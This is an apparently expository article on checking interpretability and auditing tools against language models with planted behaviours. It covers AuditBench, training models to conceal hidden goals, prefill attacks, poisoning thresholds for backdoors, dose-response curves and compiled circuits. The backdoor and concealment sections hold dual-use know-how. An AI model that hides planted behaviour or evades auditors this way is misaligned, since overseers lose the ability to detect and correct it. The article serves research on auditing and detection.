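# Testing interpretability methods on models with planted behaviours, and whether detection should scale with strength

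## Planted behaviours and what they are used to test

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs, while alignment auditing searches models for hidden or unintended behaviour. Both rely on tools that turn the numbers inside a model, or a large sample of its answers, into a description that a person can read. Researchers commonly test whether such descriptions are true by planting a known behaviour in a model and seeing whether the tool helps an auditor find it without being told what it is.

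Developers design the process that sets an ordinary model's billions of numerical weights, but they almost never understand the mechanisms that result (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, nobody can check an explanation of it directly (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Would this change your answer?*). For example, if a tool reports that a chatbot flatters its users because it has learned to predict their approval, the report may be correct or may only sound correct. Sharkey and colleagues list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and cases where different methods gave different accounts of the same phenomenon.

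Researchers train or build a test model to have a behaviour, rule or circuit they have chosen. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether a tool's answer is correct. Researchers often call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice on which biologists develop methods before applying them to other species. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic compares the work to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

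The case for planting behaviours in safety research goes back to *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023). Their main concern was deception, because a model that is very good at deceiving people will also evade the methods meant to detect it. Waiting for such models to arise naturally is therefore a poor plan. They proposed starting with models deliberately designed to be deceptive, learning which techniques catch them, and applying the lessons to models whose honesty is in doubt. Failure would be useful too, since researchers would then have a concrete model that defeats the technique.

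The weakness of planted behaviours is that they may differ from behaviours that arise by accident. Hubinger and colleagues addressed this with a scale of realism. At the lowest level, a model shows the behaviour after explicit training or prompting, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. At the highest level, the behaviour appears despite training meant to discourage it. Most models that researchers now use to evaluate interpretability tools are near the bottom of this scale.

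### One behaviour, from training to score

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares training methods. The researchers wanted a small language model that favours Italian dishes when food comes up and otherwise behaves normally. They used OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights and fully published training data. One late stage of its training uses 378,301 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and one is marked as better. The researchers selected pairs about food, had another language model rewrite the better answer to favour something Italian, left the worse answer unchanged, and ran the training stage again. The rewriting changed roughly 1.2 per cent of the pairs.

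They then checked that the new model had learned the preference. The behaviour was faint even on 435 prompts about food, where the model's expression rate, the share of its answers that favoured Italian cooking, was 11.5 per cent, against 3.0 per cent for a model without the planted preference. The preference did not show on 1,000 prompts about other subjects.

The auditor in this study is another language model, which is not told what the researchers planted. The researchers ran the test model and the original on 20 prompts unrelated to food, recorded the internal activity of each, and subtracted one record from the other. A tool called an activation oracle turned the differences into verbal descriptions, 50 for each prompt. The auditor read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed which behaviour the training had introduced. A judge, also a language model, was given the right answer and marked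 each guess twice, once leniently for naming the right topic and once against stricter criteria. The researchers collected 240 guesses per model. A model's detection rate was the share of passing marks at whichever of two network layers did better.

Several choices in a study's design can change the detection rate, most obviously how lenient the judge is. In *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 test models with 14 different planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let the auditor submit ten predictions and counted a success if any matched. Detection rates from two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are percentages.

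### How the behaviour gets in

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, targeted set of examples. Each example shifts the weights slightly to make the desired kind of text more probable. Full fine-tuning, which Szablewski and colleagues used, can change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter has about one million adjustable numbers instead of 67 million. Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters to plant their behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

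Transcript training uses sample conversations that show the behaviour. For each behaviour in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays it, and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model would otherwise behave normally. Synthetic-document training uses invented texts that describe the behaviour. For this method, they generated 40,000 documents about evaluations of a fictitious model called PRISM-4, in which the evaluators had supposedly observed the behaviour. When a prompt later tells the trained model that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe. The Italian-food study generated its own synthetic documents, with the preference embedded in news articles, advertisements and résumés.

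Preference training uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, like the food pairs above. These studies usually use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far the new model drifts. The two answers can be identical except for the planted trait. In a companion experiment on false facts about baking, Szablewski and colleagues built pairs that differed in a single claim, such as an oven temperature of 450°F where 350°F is correct.

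Many test models are then trained further not to admit the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted it when asked. Such a model is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aims, so the researchers trained the models to resist prompts designed to extract an admission.

### The tools

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and adds to. Activations change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine what it writes next. White-box tools read or change weights or activations, while black-box tools use only the model's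 inputs and outputs.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens. If "pasta" and "risotto" rank high while the model is answering a question about trains, that may be a clue to a planted behaviour.

The logit lens works badly in early layers because a model encodes things differently at different layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. If *h* is the activation at a given layer and *W* is the unembedding matrix, the logit lens computes *Wh* and the Jacobian lens computes *WJh*, leaving aside a rescaling step that both share. The matrix *J* is the effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged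 over a thousand prompts. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens outputs a list of single tokens, so its basic form has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to spell.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Szablewski and colleagues tried a dictionary of 16,384 features. Each feature has a short label for what it seems to respond to, and an auditor reads the labels of the most active ones, so the auditor relies on the labels as well as the decomposition.

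A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations, where the lenses read them, while the model writes. They then compare the steered text with the normal text. Sheshadri and colleagues took one such direction from the difference between honest and dishonest responses, hoping that adding it would make a model more forthcoming.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and exercises in guessing the text around an activation. In the paper's opening example, a test model has learned to make the user guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle receives that model's activations and names both the game and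 the word.

Model diffing compares a trained model with the model it was trained from. Many of the tools above can be applied to the difference between the two models' activations, which cancels out much of what the prompt itself contributes. Diffing requires access to the earlier model. Szablewski and colleagues caution that many frontier models have no natural reference model, which makes results from diffing harder to apply to them.

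Prefilling is a black-box tool in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is", and the model continues from there. A model trained not to confess may have learned to refuse when asked directly, but not to avoid completing a confession that has already been started.

### Controls and false alarms

In a laboratory test, a positive control is a sample known to contain the substance being tested for. If the test misses it, the test is at fault. A test model can serve as a positive control for an auditing tool, but only if it really has the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checks this in 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, using two criteria set in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and had to exceed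 the untrained Qwen3-14B by a margin whose 95 per cent confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, it is hard to say whether the tool or the planting failed. The criteria are strict, though, and the Italian-food model, at 11.5 per cent, would have failed the first.

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, where a method detects a behaviour the model does not have. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion, because it made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar errors in research on neural networks. Sparse autoencoders, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations)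 and methods for finding circuits can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a randomised copy of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The first remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and check whether the result for the real network is clearly different.

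For audits, the closer comparison is a clean model, which has no planted behaviour. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models, or of runs on them, in which the tool reports a behaviour anyway. Instead of clean models, Szablewski and colleagues used the auditor's guesses about models with a different planted behaviour, a fixation on submarines, and had the Italian-food judge mark them. This put the ceiling on accidental matches at 2.7 per cent in one layer and zero in the other. The procedure guards against a judge that accepts wrong guesses, but it does not measure how often the auditor would report a behaviour in a clean model.

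Clean models can also show the behaviours being tested. Before any planting, OLMo2-1B mentioned submarines in 20.7 per cent of its answers to prompts about military matters. A tool that reports the clean model's tendency to mention submarines is arguably correct, so a scoring scheme that counts this report as a false alarm is not measuring accuracy.

### Three questions in one word

When researchers write that a tool "found" a planted behaviour, they may mean that it can detect whether a model has one. Much of the work on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, tests this ability. These tests need clean models as well as models with planted behaviours.

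Detection may instead mean that an auditor said what the behaviour is. In both the Italian-food audit and AuditBench, the auditor has to name the behaviour. AuditBench's auditor is an investigator agent, a language model that questions the test model over many turns with a given set of tools. Both tasks presuppose that there is a behaviour to name, so a high score doesn't show whether the same auditor would report nothing when given a clean model.

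The most demanding meaning is that somebody has worked out how the model computes the behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reveal this. The researchers who rewrote the food answers know what they rewarded and measured what the model then did, but they do not know which internal steps the model learned. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the features that produced a dataset's labels and the features that a model uses, which may include spurious ones.

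To know a model's mechanism in advance, researchers have to control its construction more tightly, for instance by writing a small network's weights by hand or compiling a simple program into them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test of this kind, in which developers ran their tool for tracing behaviour to internal components on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that larger, trained networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well.

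### Dose and detection

Pharmacologists generally expect a drug's effect to grow with the dose. Researchers can similarly test whether an auditing tool detects a planted behaviour more often when there is more of it. A dose-response curve plots the detection rate against the dose, and may have a threshold below which the tool finds nothing, a slope, and a plateau. Dose can mean the quantity of training data, the size of the change to the weights, the strength of a signal in the activations, or the expression rate, and these need not rise together. The Italian-food model's dose is 1.2 per cent when measured by training pairs and 11.5 per cent when measured by answers. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues asked an early form of this question: how would success at catching planted failures scale with model size, training compute and the amount of fine-tuning?

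## Theory: when detection should rise with strength

To plot detection against strength, a researcher first has to choose whether to measure strength by the amount of training data, the size of the weight change, the strength of the internal signal, or how often the model shows the behaviour. The same tool can produce a smooth curve with one measure and a sudden step with another.

### Four doses

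The number of training examples is the easiest dose to set, but the behaviour does not strengthen smoothly as that number rises. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate other software, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. It counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of attempts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a backdoor, whatever their share of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. Among installed backdoors, more examples did not produce stronger ones, although the cut-off meant that their success rates could only range from 90 to 100 per cent.

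*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar threshold in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Measured as a share of training text, the dose would therefore differ about twentyfold between models that learned the same thing.

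The size of the weight change is the distance between the trained model's weights and the original ones. It reflects everything the model learned in training, including from the ordinary conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in with their planted behaviours, so a large change may have little to do with the planted behaviour. Weights are also not interchangeable with activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concerns models that become harmful across many subjects after fine-tuning on bad data about one. The researchers found a small group of directions in the activations that this training uses. Removing those directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented the broad harmfulness, but applying the same operation to the weights had no effect.

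The internal signal is how active a feature or direction is. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a feature labelled "toxic persona" became more active as the share of incorrect code and health advice in the training data rose, and the increase was already visible at 5 per cent. Other features that helped cause the harmful behaviour also changed smoothly with the share, but some did not increase, so a tool that measured one of those would not show a rising signal.

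A signal can be strong in a model's activations without showing up in its answers. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy. In all 190 scorable trials of one test, the model answered that nothing had changed, although its activations had been altered in 94 of them.

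Expression rate is the dose closest to what a user would notice, but it depends on the prompts, as it did for the Italian-food model. The learning thresholds above also make low expression rates hard to produce, because halving the training data may remove the behaviour instead of halving its rate.

Most published dose-response criteria in interpretability concern the strength of an experimenter's intervention. The researcher takes one trained model, gradually adds a steering vector or removes a component, and measures how much the behaviour changes. In the persona-subspace study, for example, injecting the directions into an untouched model produced more misalignment at higher strengths. This is evidence that the directions cause the behaviour, but it does not show how often an auditor would find the behaviour in models that had learned it more or less strongly. Measuring that requires a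 series of separately trained models.

### The detection curve

A logistic curve is a convenient description of how detection might depend on dose. For a dose *x*, the detection rate is

*D*(*x*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*) / (1 + (*h*/*x*)^*s*)

where *f* is the false-alarm floor, *h* the half-detection dose, *s* the slope and *c* the ceiling. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the dose. Without the floor it is the Hill equation, a standard formula in pharmacology that goes back to Archibald Hill's work on haemoglobin in 1910. Consider an imaginary tool with a floor of 0.05, a ceiling of 0.85, a slope of 1 and a half-detection dose of 0.5 per cent, measured as expression rate. It reports the behaviour in 5 per cent of clean models, in 45 per cent of models that show it in one response out of 200, and in 69 per cent of models that show it in one out of 50.

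The floor has to be measured on clean models. If it were 0.40 instead of 0.05, a detection rate of 0.45 would be nearly worthless. The half-detection dose, where the rate is midway between floor and ceiling, measures the tool's sensitivity. If the slope is steep, a study that tests only one dose can make the same tool look perfect or useless, depending on the dose. A shallow slope suggests that something other than dose, perhaps the training method or the subject of the behaviour, strongly affects detection. A ceiling below 1 means that the tool misses some test models however strong the behaviour becomes. For example, a lens that outputs single tokens may never identify a behaviour that no single token describes.

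The detection rate at a given strength also depends on the rule for declaring a detection. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper from outside interpretability, audits models for an unfair advantage on the published form of benchmark questions. It tested the audit by planting advantages of known size in simulated data. The full rule requires two separate statistical intervals to exclude zero. It raised a false alarm in at most 0.4 per cent of audits, but with 200 questions it detected a ten-point advantage in only 5 per cent of audits on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 11 per cent on the science benchmark ARC. The main interval alone detected the same advantage in 96 and 100 per cent of audits.

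Ferrara specifies a more elaborate dose model for the introspection experiments. The log-odds that a model reports a change are

β₀ + β₁*z* + *z* *g*(δ) + *b*(item) + *b*(site) + *b*(model)

Here *z* is 1 when the researcher has altered the activations and 0 in a sham run, where the unaltered model gets the same questions. β₀ sets the false-alarm rate, and *g*(δ) adds the effect of an alteration of strength δ. The *b* terms account for differences in how often particular test items, places in the network and models produce positive reports. β₁ is the advantage that remains as the strength shrinks towards zero. Ferrara wanted to isolate this quantity because a strong alteration can disturb a model's answers directly, without the model detecting anything about its own state.

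Ferrara proposed this model but did not fit it to data. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the rates of positive reports differed by only 0.0014, so there was almost no detection to relate to dose. The analysis also required knowing which alterations had affected the tested model's answer to the benchmark question, and Ferrara had not yet scored the runs for this. Even a successful fit could not have revealed a falling curve, because Ferrara's model does not allow *g* to decrease. Researchers could adapt the design to planted behaviours by replacing sham runs with clean models, but they would have to remove that constraint to test whether detection rises.

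### What sampling finds without a tool

An auditor with no access to a model's internals can read its responses. If the model shows a behaviour in a share *p* of them, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A white-box tool improves on this only where its probability of detection is higher. The table compares reading 100 responses with using the imaginary tool described above.

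| Expression rate | Seen at least once in 100 responses | Detection rate of the imaginary tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0.2% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

At an expression rate of 2 per cent, reading a hundred responses works better than the tool. The tool is ahead at 0.2 per cent, but only nominally at 0.02 per cent, where 0.05 of its 0.08 detection rate is the false-alarm floor. Reading more responses can close the gap. At 0.2 per cent, about 1,500 responses give a 95 per cent chance of at least one example, and generating them may take less compute than running the tool. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same amount of compute.

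The formula overstates how well black-box auditing works because it assumes that the auditor uses relevant prompts and recognises the behaviour from a single example. A backdoor may never appear without its trigger. The model without the planted Italian preference still shows it in 3.0 per cent of answers about food, so a hundred answers would contain at least one example 95 per cent of the time. Flagging a model after one example would therefore raise a false alarm for nearly every clean model. The auditor would have to notice that the test model's 11.5 per cent is higher than usual, which takes a comparison model and more responses. How much a white-box tool can improve on sampling depends on how much information the activations contain that the answers do not.

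### Runs and models

Small samples make it hard to tell how detection changes with strength. If an auditor succeeds in 8 of 16 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.28 to 0.72 (by Wilson's method, which Ferrara also uses for report rates). If the same auditor succeeds in 12 of 16 runs on a model with a stronger behaviour, the interval is about 0.51 to 0.90, so the two results are compatible with either a steep rise or no rise. Quadrupling the runs to 64 at the same success rate narrows the first interval to 0.38 to 0.62.

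Running a tool many times on one model does not replace testing more models. If a tool always succeeded on half of the models trained at some dose and always failed on the rest, a thousand runs on one of them would give a detection rate of either 0 or 100 per cent with a very narrow interval, although the true rate across models was 50 per cent. The risk is greatest near a learning threshold. In *SilentCall*, the random seed for training determined whether a backdoor took hold near the threshold, and the training loss did not predict the result. The 240 guesses per model that Szablewski and colleagues collected describe each model fairly precisely, but they are little help in estimating how much detection would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Ferrara's term for differences between models would capture that variation if researchers had trained several models at each dose.

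### The case for a rising curve

The expectation that detection should grow with dose is borrowed from a well-known argument about causes of disease. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. The fifth is the "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. Annual lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors were 0.07 among non-smokers, 0.57 among those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked more. Hill thought that such a gradient added a great deal to the comparison of smokers with non-smokers, because it has a simple causal explanation. Any rival explanation would need another factor that rises with the number of cigarettes.

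If an auditing tool's reports come from the planted behaviour, a stronger behaviour should usually produce more correct reports. A tool that succeeds equally often at every strength may instead be responding to something all the test models share, such as the format of their training data. A tool that guesses common behaviours would also succeed equally often at every strength, at a rate that depends on how often its guesses happen to match the planted behaviours.

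An outcome can rise with a dose that does not cause it. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (2020) gives the example of tuberculosis, which rises with alcohol consumption because overcrowding rises with both. Researchers who plant behaviours set the dose themselves, which removes many such confounders, but adding examples also means more training overall. A tool that registered only how much a model had changed would therefore also show detection rising with dose. Ferrara's results suggest that this could happen. In seven of eight models, random disturbances of the activations produced more reports of a change than targeted alterations did. For Phi-4, the rates were 58.0 per cent for random disturbances and 29.5 per cent for targeted alterations. The comparisons were unpaired, however, and for most of the models Ferrara had matched the random disturbance only roughly to the alteration.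 A dose series for planted behaviours would need a control series of models trained on equal amounts of harmless data.

Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned online framework for judging claims that a component of a network carries out a particular computation, includes a version of Hill's criterion for interpretability. Researchers must vary the strength of an intervention and show that the effect rises steadily, with a threshold and a plateau. The framework is inconsistent about how many strengths they must test. *Criterion E2* requires at least seven, while *External Validity* requires at least five and a fit (R²) above 0.8. A page on the pharmacological background recommends "at least five and preferably seven".

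Mechanistic Validity gives the Hill equation as the curve to fit and calls for tracking damage to unrelated abilities at each strength.

The framework calls for a plateau because a specific mechanism can only be driven so far, whereas general damage to the model keeps growing. Its case for a threshold is weaker when the outcome is detection, because the statistics alone can produce one. With 100 questions instead of 200, the audit in *CleanScore* detected no advantages of up to ten points and only 4 per cent of twenty-point ones, because its interval was too wide. The requirement of a steady rise also conflicts with an invented example on the framework's own pharmacology page. As a steering vector gets stronger, accuracy on a grammar task climbs from 62.1 to 71.9 per cent, then drops to 68.1 per cent at the highest strength, where the model's general command of language has deteriorated.

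### Why a sound tool's curve may not rise

Hill did not require the gradient. He thought a higher death rate among light smokers than heavy ones would have weakened the case against tobacco without necessarily destroying it, and he regarded none of his nine considerations as indispensable. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, notes that some later writers ask only that the curve have the shape predicted by a theory of the particular case, even if it does not rise throughout. This standard is more defensible for planted behaviours, because a sound tool can produce a curve that does not rise throughout for several known reasons.

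Saturation is the simplest reason detection might not rise with strength. If a tool already identifies the weakest model in a series almost every time, stronger ones can barely improve its score. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes the same problem in experiments on why models refuse requests. Swapping activations between harmful and harmless versions of a request shifted refusal consistently in OLMo-3. In Llama-3.1 the effects scattered in both directions, because the model already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests and had little room to refuse more. The same swap shifted Llama's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the method worked and that refusal was saturated. Choosing doses near the middle of the curve avoids this, if such doses exist. GPT-OSS-20B switches abruptly between complying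 and refusing, and only 5.6 per cent of the test requests fell in the middle range.

When a model learns a backdoor only above a threshold number of poisoned examples, detection rises in a step, because even a perfect tool would find nothing below the threshold. Averaging over training runs can make this step look like a slope. Suppose that 30 per cent of runs install a backdoor at one dose of poisoned examples and all of them do at a higher dose, and that a tool identifies 90 per cent of installed backdoors. Its detection rate rises from 27 to 90 per cent, but plotting the same results against expression rate would show that the tool had not improved.

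Detection also depends on the harmless training data. In *SilentCall*, harmless examples kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor stopped being hidden, and an auditor could catch it without knowing the trigger. Two models trained on the same number of poisoned examples can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to audit.

Detection may also fall as a behaviour gets stronger. Further training can make a behaviour more precise, so that the model shows it more reliably in the intended circumstances and less often in similar ones. The behaviour is then clearer to an auditor who tests the intended circumstances, but the auditor has fewer clues to what those circumstances are. In at least one experiment, detection fell at both ends of the dose range. Theoretical work has shown that some fully effective backdoors can be infeasible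 to detect.

### What a null result needs

When a tool finds nothing at any dose, the behaviour may be invisible to it, or the measurement may not work at all. Reblitz-Richardson documents a case in which only a positive control distinguished the two. The measurement scores how far one direction in a model's activations lies within a small group of others, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Reblitz-Richardson used it to test whether the directions behind refusal overlap with those for moral content, and checked it by scoring each known moral direction against the moral group. At the token just before OLMo-3-Instruct begins its answer, these known positives scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold for a meaningful score, which was set using random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's activations.

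A low score for refusal at that token would have shown nothing, since directions known to belong to the group also failed there. They failed because activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so a typical random direction already overlaps with any group of three by roughly √(3/14.7), or 0.45. At the tokens that carry the request, activations vary much more widely and the known positives behaved as expected. Reblitz-Richardson established this failure on one model. At a similarly narrow point in GPT-OSS-20B, the known positives passed, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.48, so researchers have to repeat the control wherever they use the instrument.

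A positive control can also be too easy. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report alterations, and it answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs. This rules out a broken procedure as the reason the ordinary models failed, but it does not show how weak a signal the procedure could detect. Ferrara separately calculated an upper limit on any ability the data could have missed. The ordinary models' advantage was less than 0.15 percentage points over chance, which is ranking an altered run above a sham run 50 per cent of the time.

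For planted behaviours, the equivalent is to state the smallest dose an audit could have detected. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) criticises audits of leaked benchmark questions for omitting this figure, and its results show that a formula may not give it accurately. A standard approximation for the number of questions an audit needs was too low in all nine cases tested, at 54 to 86 per cent of the real requirement. Simulating the actual test gave sample sizes that were large enough.

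## Synthetic data and constructed circuits

To test whether a tool correctly identifies a model's internal steps, researchers need a mechanism they fixed in advance. They can write the mechanism as a short program and build a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that runs it. They can also leave out the model, generate artificial activations from a list of directions, and check whether the tool recovers the list.

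### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match these parts. Tracr compiles an operation on single tokens into an MLP layer, and an operation that selects positions and averages a value over them into an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer.

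Their main example, frac_prevs, computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It has two steps:

- is_x: 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
- frac_prevs: the average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the model outputs the running averages 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

To compile the program, Tracr builds a graph of which variable depends on which and works out the values each can take. It translates is_x into an MLP layer that acts as a lookup table, and frac_prevs into an attention head that gives equal weight to the current token and every earlier one. It then assigns these pieces to layers and fills in the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the activations. Of the finished model's 14 dimensions, twelve encode the input, one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs. Because the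 layers come in attention-MLP pairs, the model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, so a tool is wrong if it reports that the last MLP layer contributes to the answer.

### Training a model to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, thought that compiled models were a poor test because they look so little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables never share dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions (superposition). A tool tuned on compiled models might rely on these properties and fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues objected that this leaves the empty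 components empty.

Their alternative was to train a new transformer to follow the compiled one's circuit, the set of components and connections that carry out the task. The training uses interchange interventions, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace one component's activation with its value from another input. Suppose the first input to frac_prevs is "x a c x" and the second is "a a c x". Replacing is_x with its values from the second input changes the last output from 1/2 to 1/4. The new transformer has a component assigned to is_x, and the training penalises the transformer if the same swap in that component doesn't have the same effect.

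An earlier version of this training never swapped components outside the assigned circuit, so those components could perform part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 using one of its three nodes. It can give perfect answers and pass every swap on the assigned node while the other two nodes still affect the output. Their method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, therefore adds a penalty for any change in output when a component outside the circuit is swapped. They trained their 16 main models until swaps inside the circuit matched the compiled model in 100 per cent of validation cases and swaps outside it never changed the output. Of the 86 models in the full collection, InterpBench, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found by hand in the language model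 GPT-2.

The ground truth is slightly less exact than in a compiled model. Only components in the circuit affected the output when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average values, but some components outside it also did when activations were replaced with zeros. They note that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", although researchers widely consider zeroing activations an unreliable test.

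### How circuit-finding tools scored

A circuit-finding tool ranks a model's connections by how likely each is to belong to the circuit. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Gupta and colleagues compared five tools on the 16 main models. ACDC tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible, and they tested one version that masks components and another that masks connections. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant averages the gradients over several steps. ACDC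 clearly beat the component version of subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from that version about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good. The averaging variant of edge attribution patching was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, but the plain version did poorly.

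The way the models were made may partly explain this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the correct output. Tools that depend on gradients would then do worse on these models than on an ordinary one.

Later benchmarks moved towards ordinary language models and gave up exact ground truth. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, considered InterpBench's tasks relatively simple because people had designed the circuits by hand. Their benchmark scores a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the behaviour when researchers disable the rest of the network. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries in a competition on this benchmark did particularly well when they combined several tools or filtered out components with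 unstable effects. Unlike comparison with a known circuit, faithfulness depends on how researchers disable components. They can set a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

The most recent AUROC results on constructed circuits are high. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict circuits, using models whose circuits were given, and then applied it to 16 models it had not seen. To enlarge InterpBench for this purpose, they trained models on 30 more programs, but only 8 passed their check that the new model reproduced the original computation. The network's median AUROC was 0.946, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. A control version that could not pass information between connections still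 reached 0.926. A second method, fitted separately to each model without access to any true circuit, reached 0.950.

The network trained on known circuits may have learned patterns specific to how those circuits were constructed, as well as patterns common to circuits in general, and the held-out models were constructed the same way. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting. They know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

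Finding a circuit does not show what its components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 84 InterpBench circuits with the location of each already marked. The agents ran experiments on 163 components and described the role of each. The best agent chose the correct label from five broad roles for 79 per cent of components, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common label. Describing the components in free text was harder, and the best agent averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score for describing a circuit's overall task was 83 per cent, but the agents also saw examples of inputs and outputs, so they may have reached some of those answers without relying much on the circuit.

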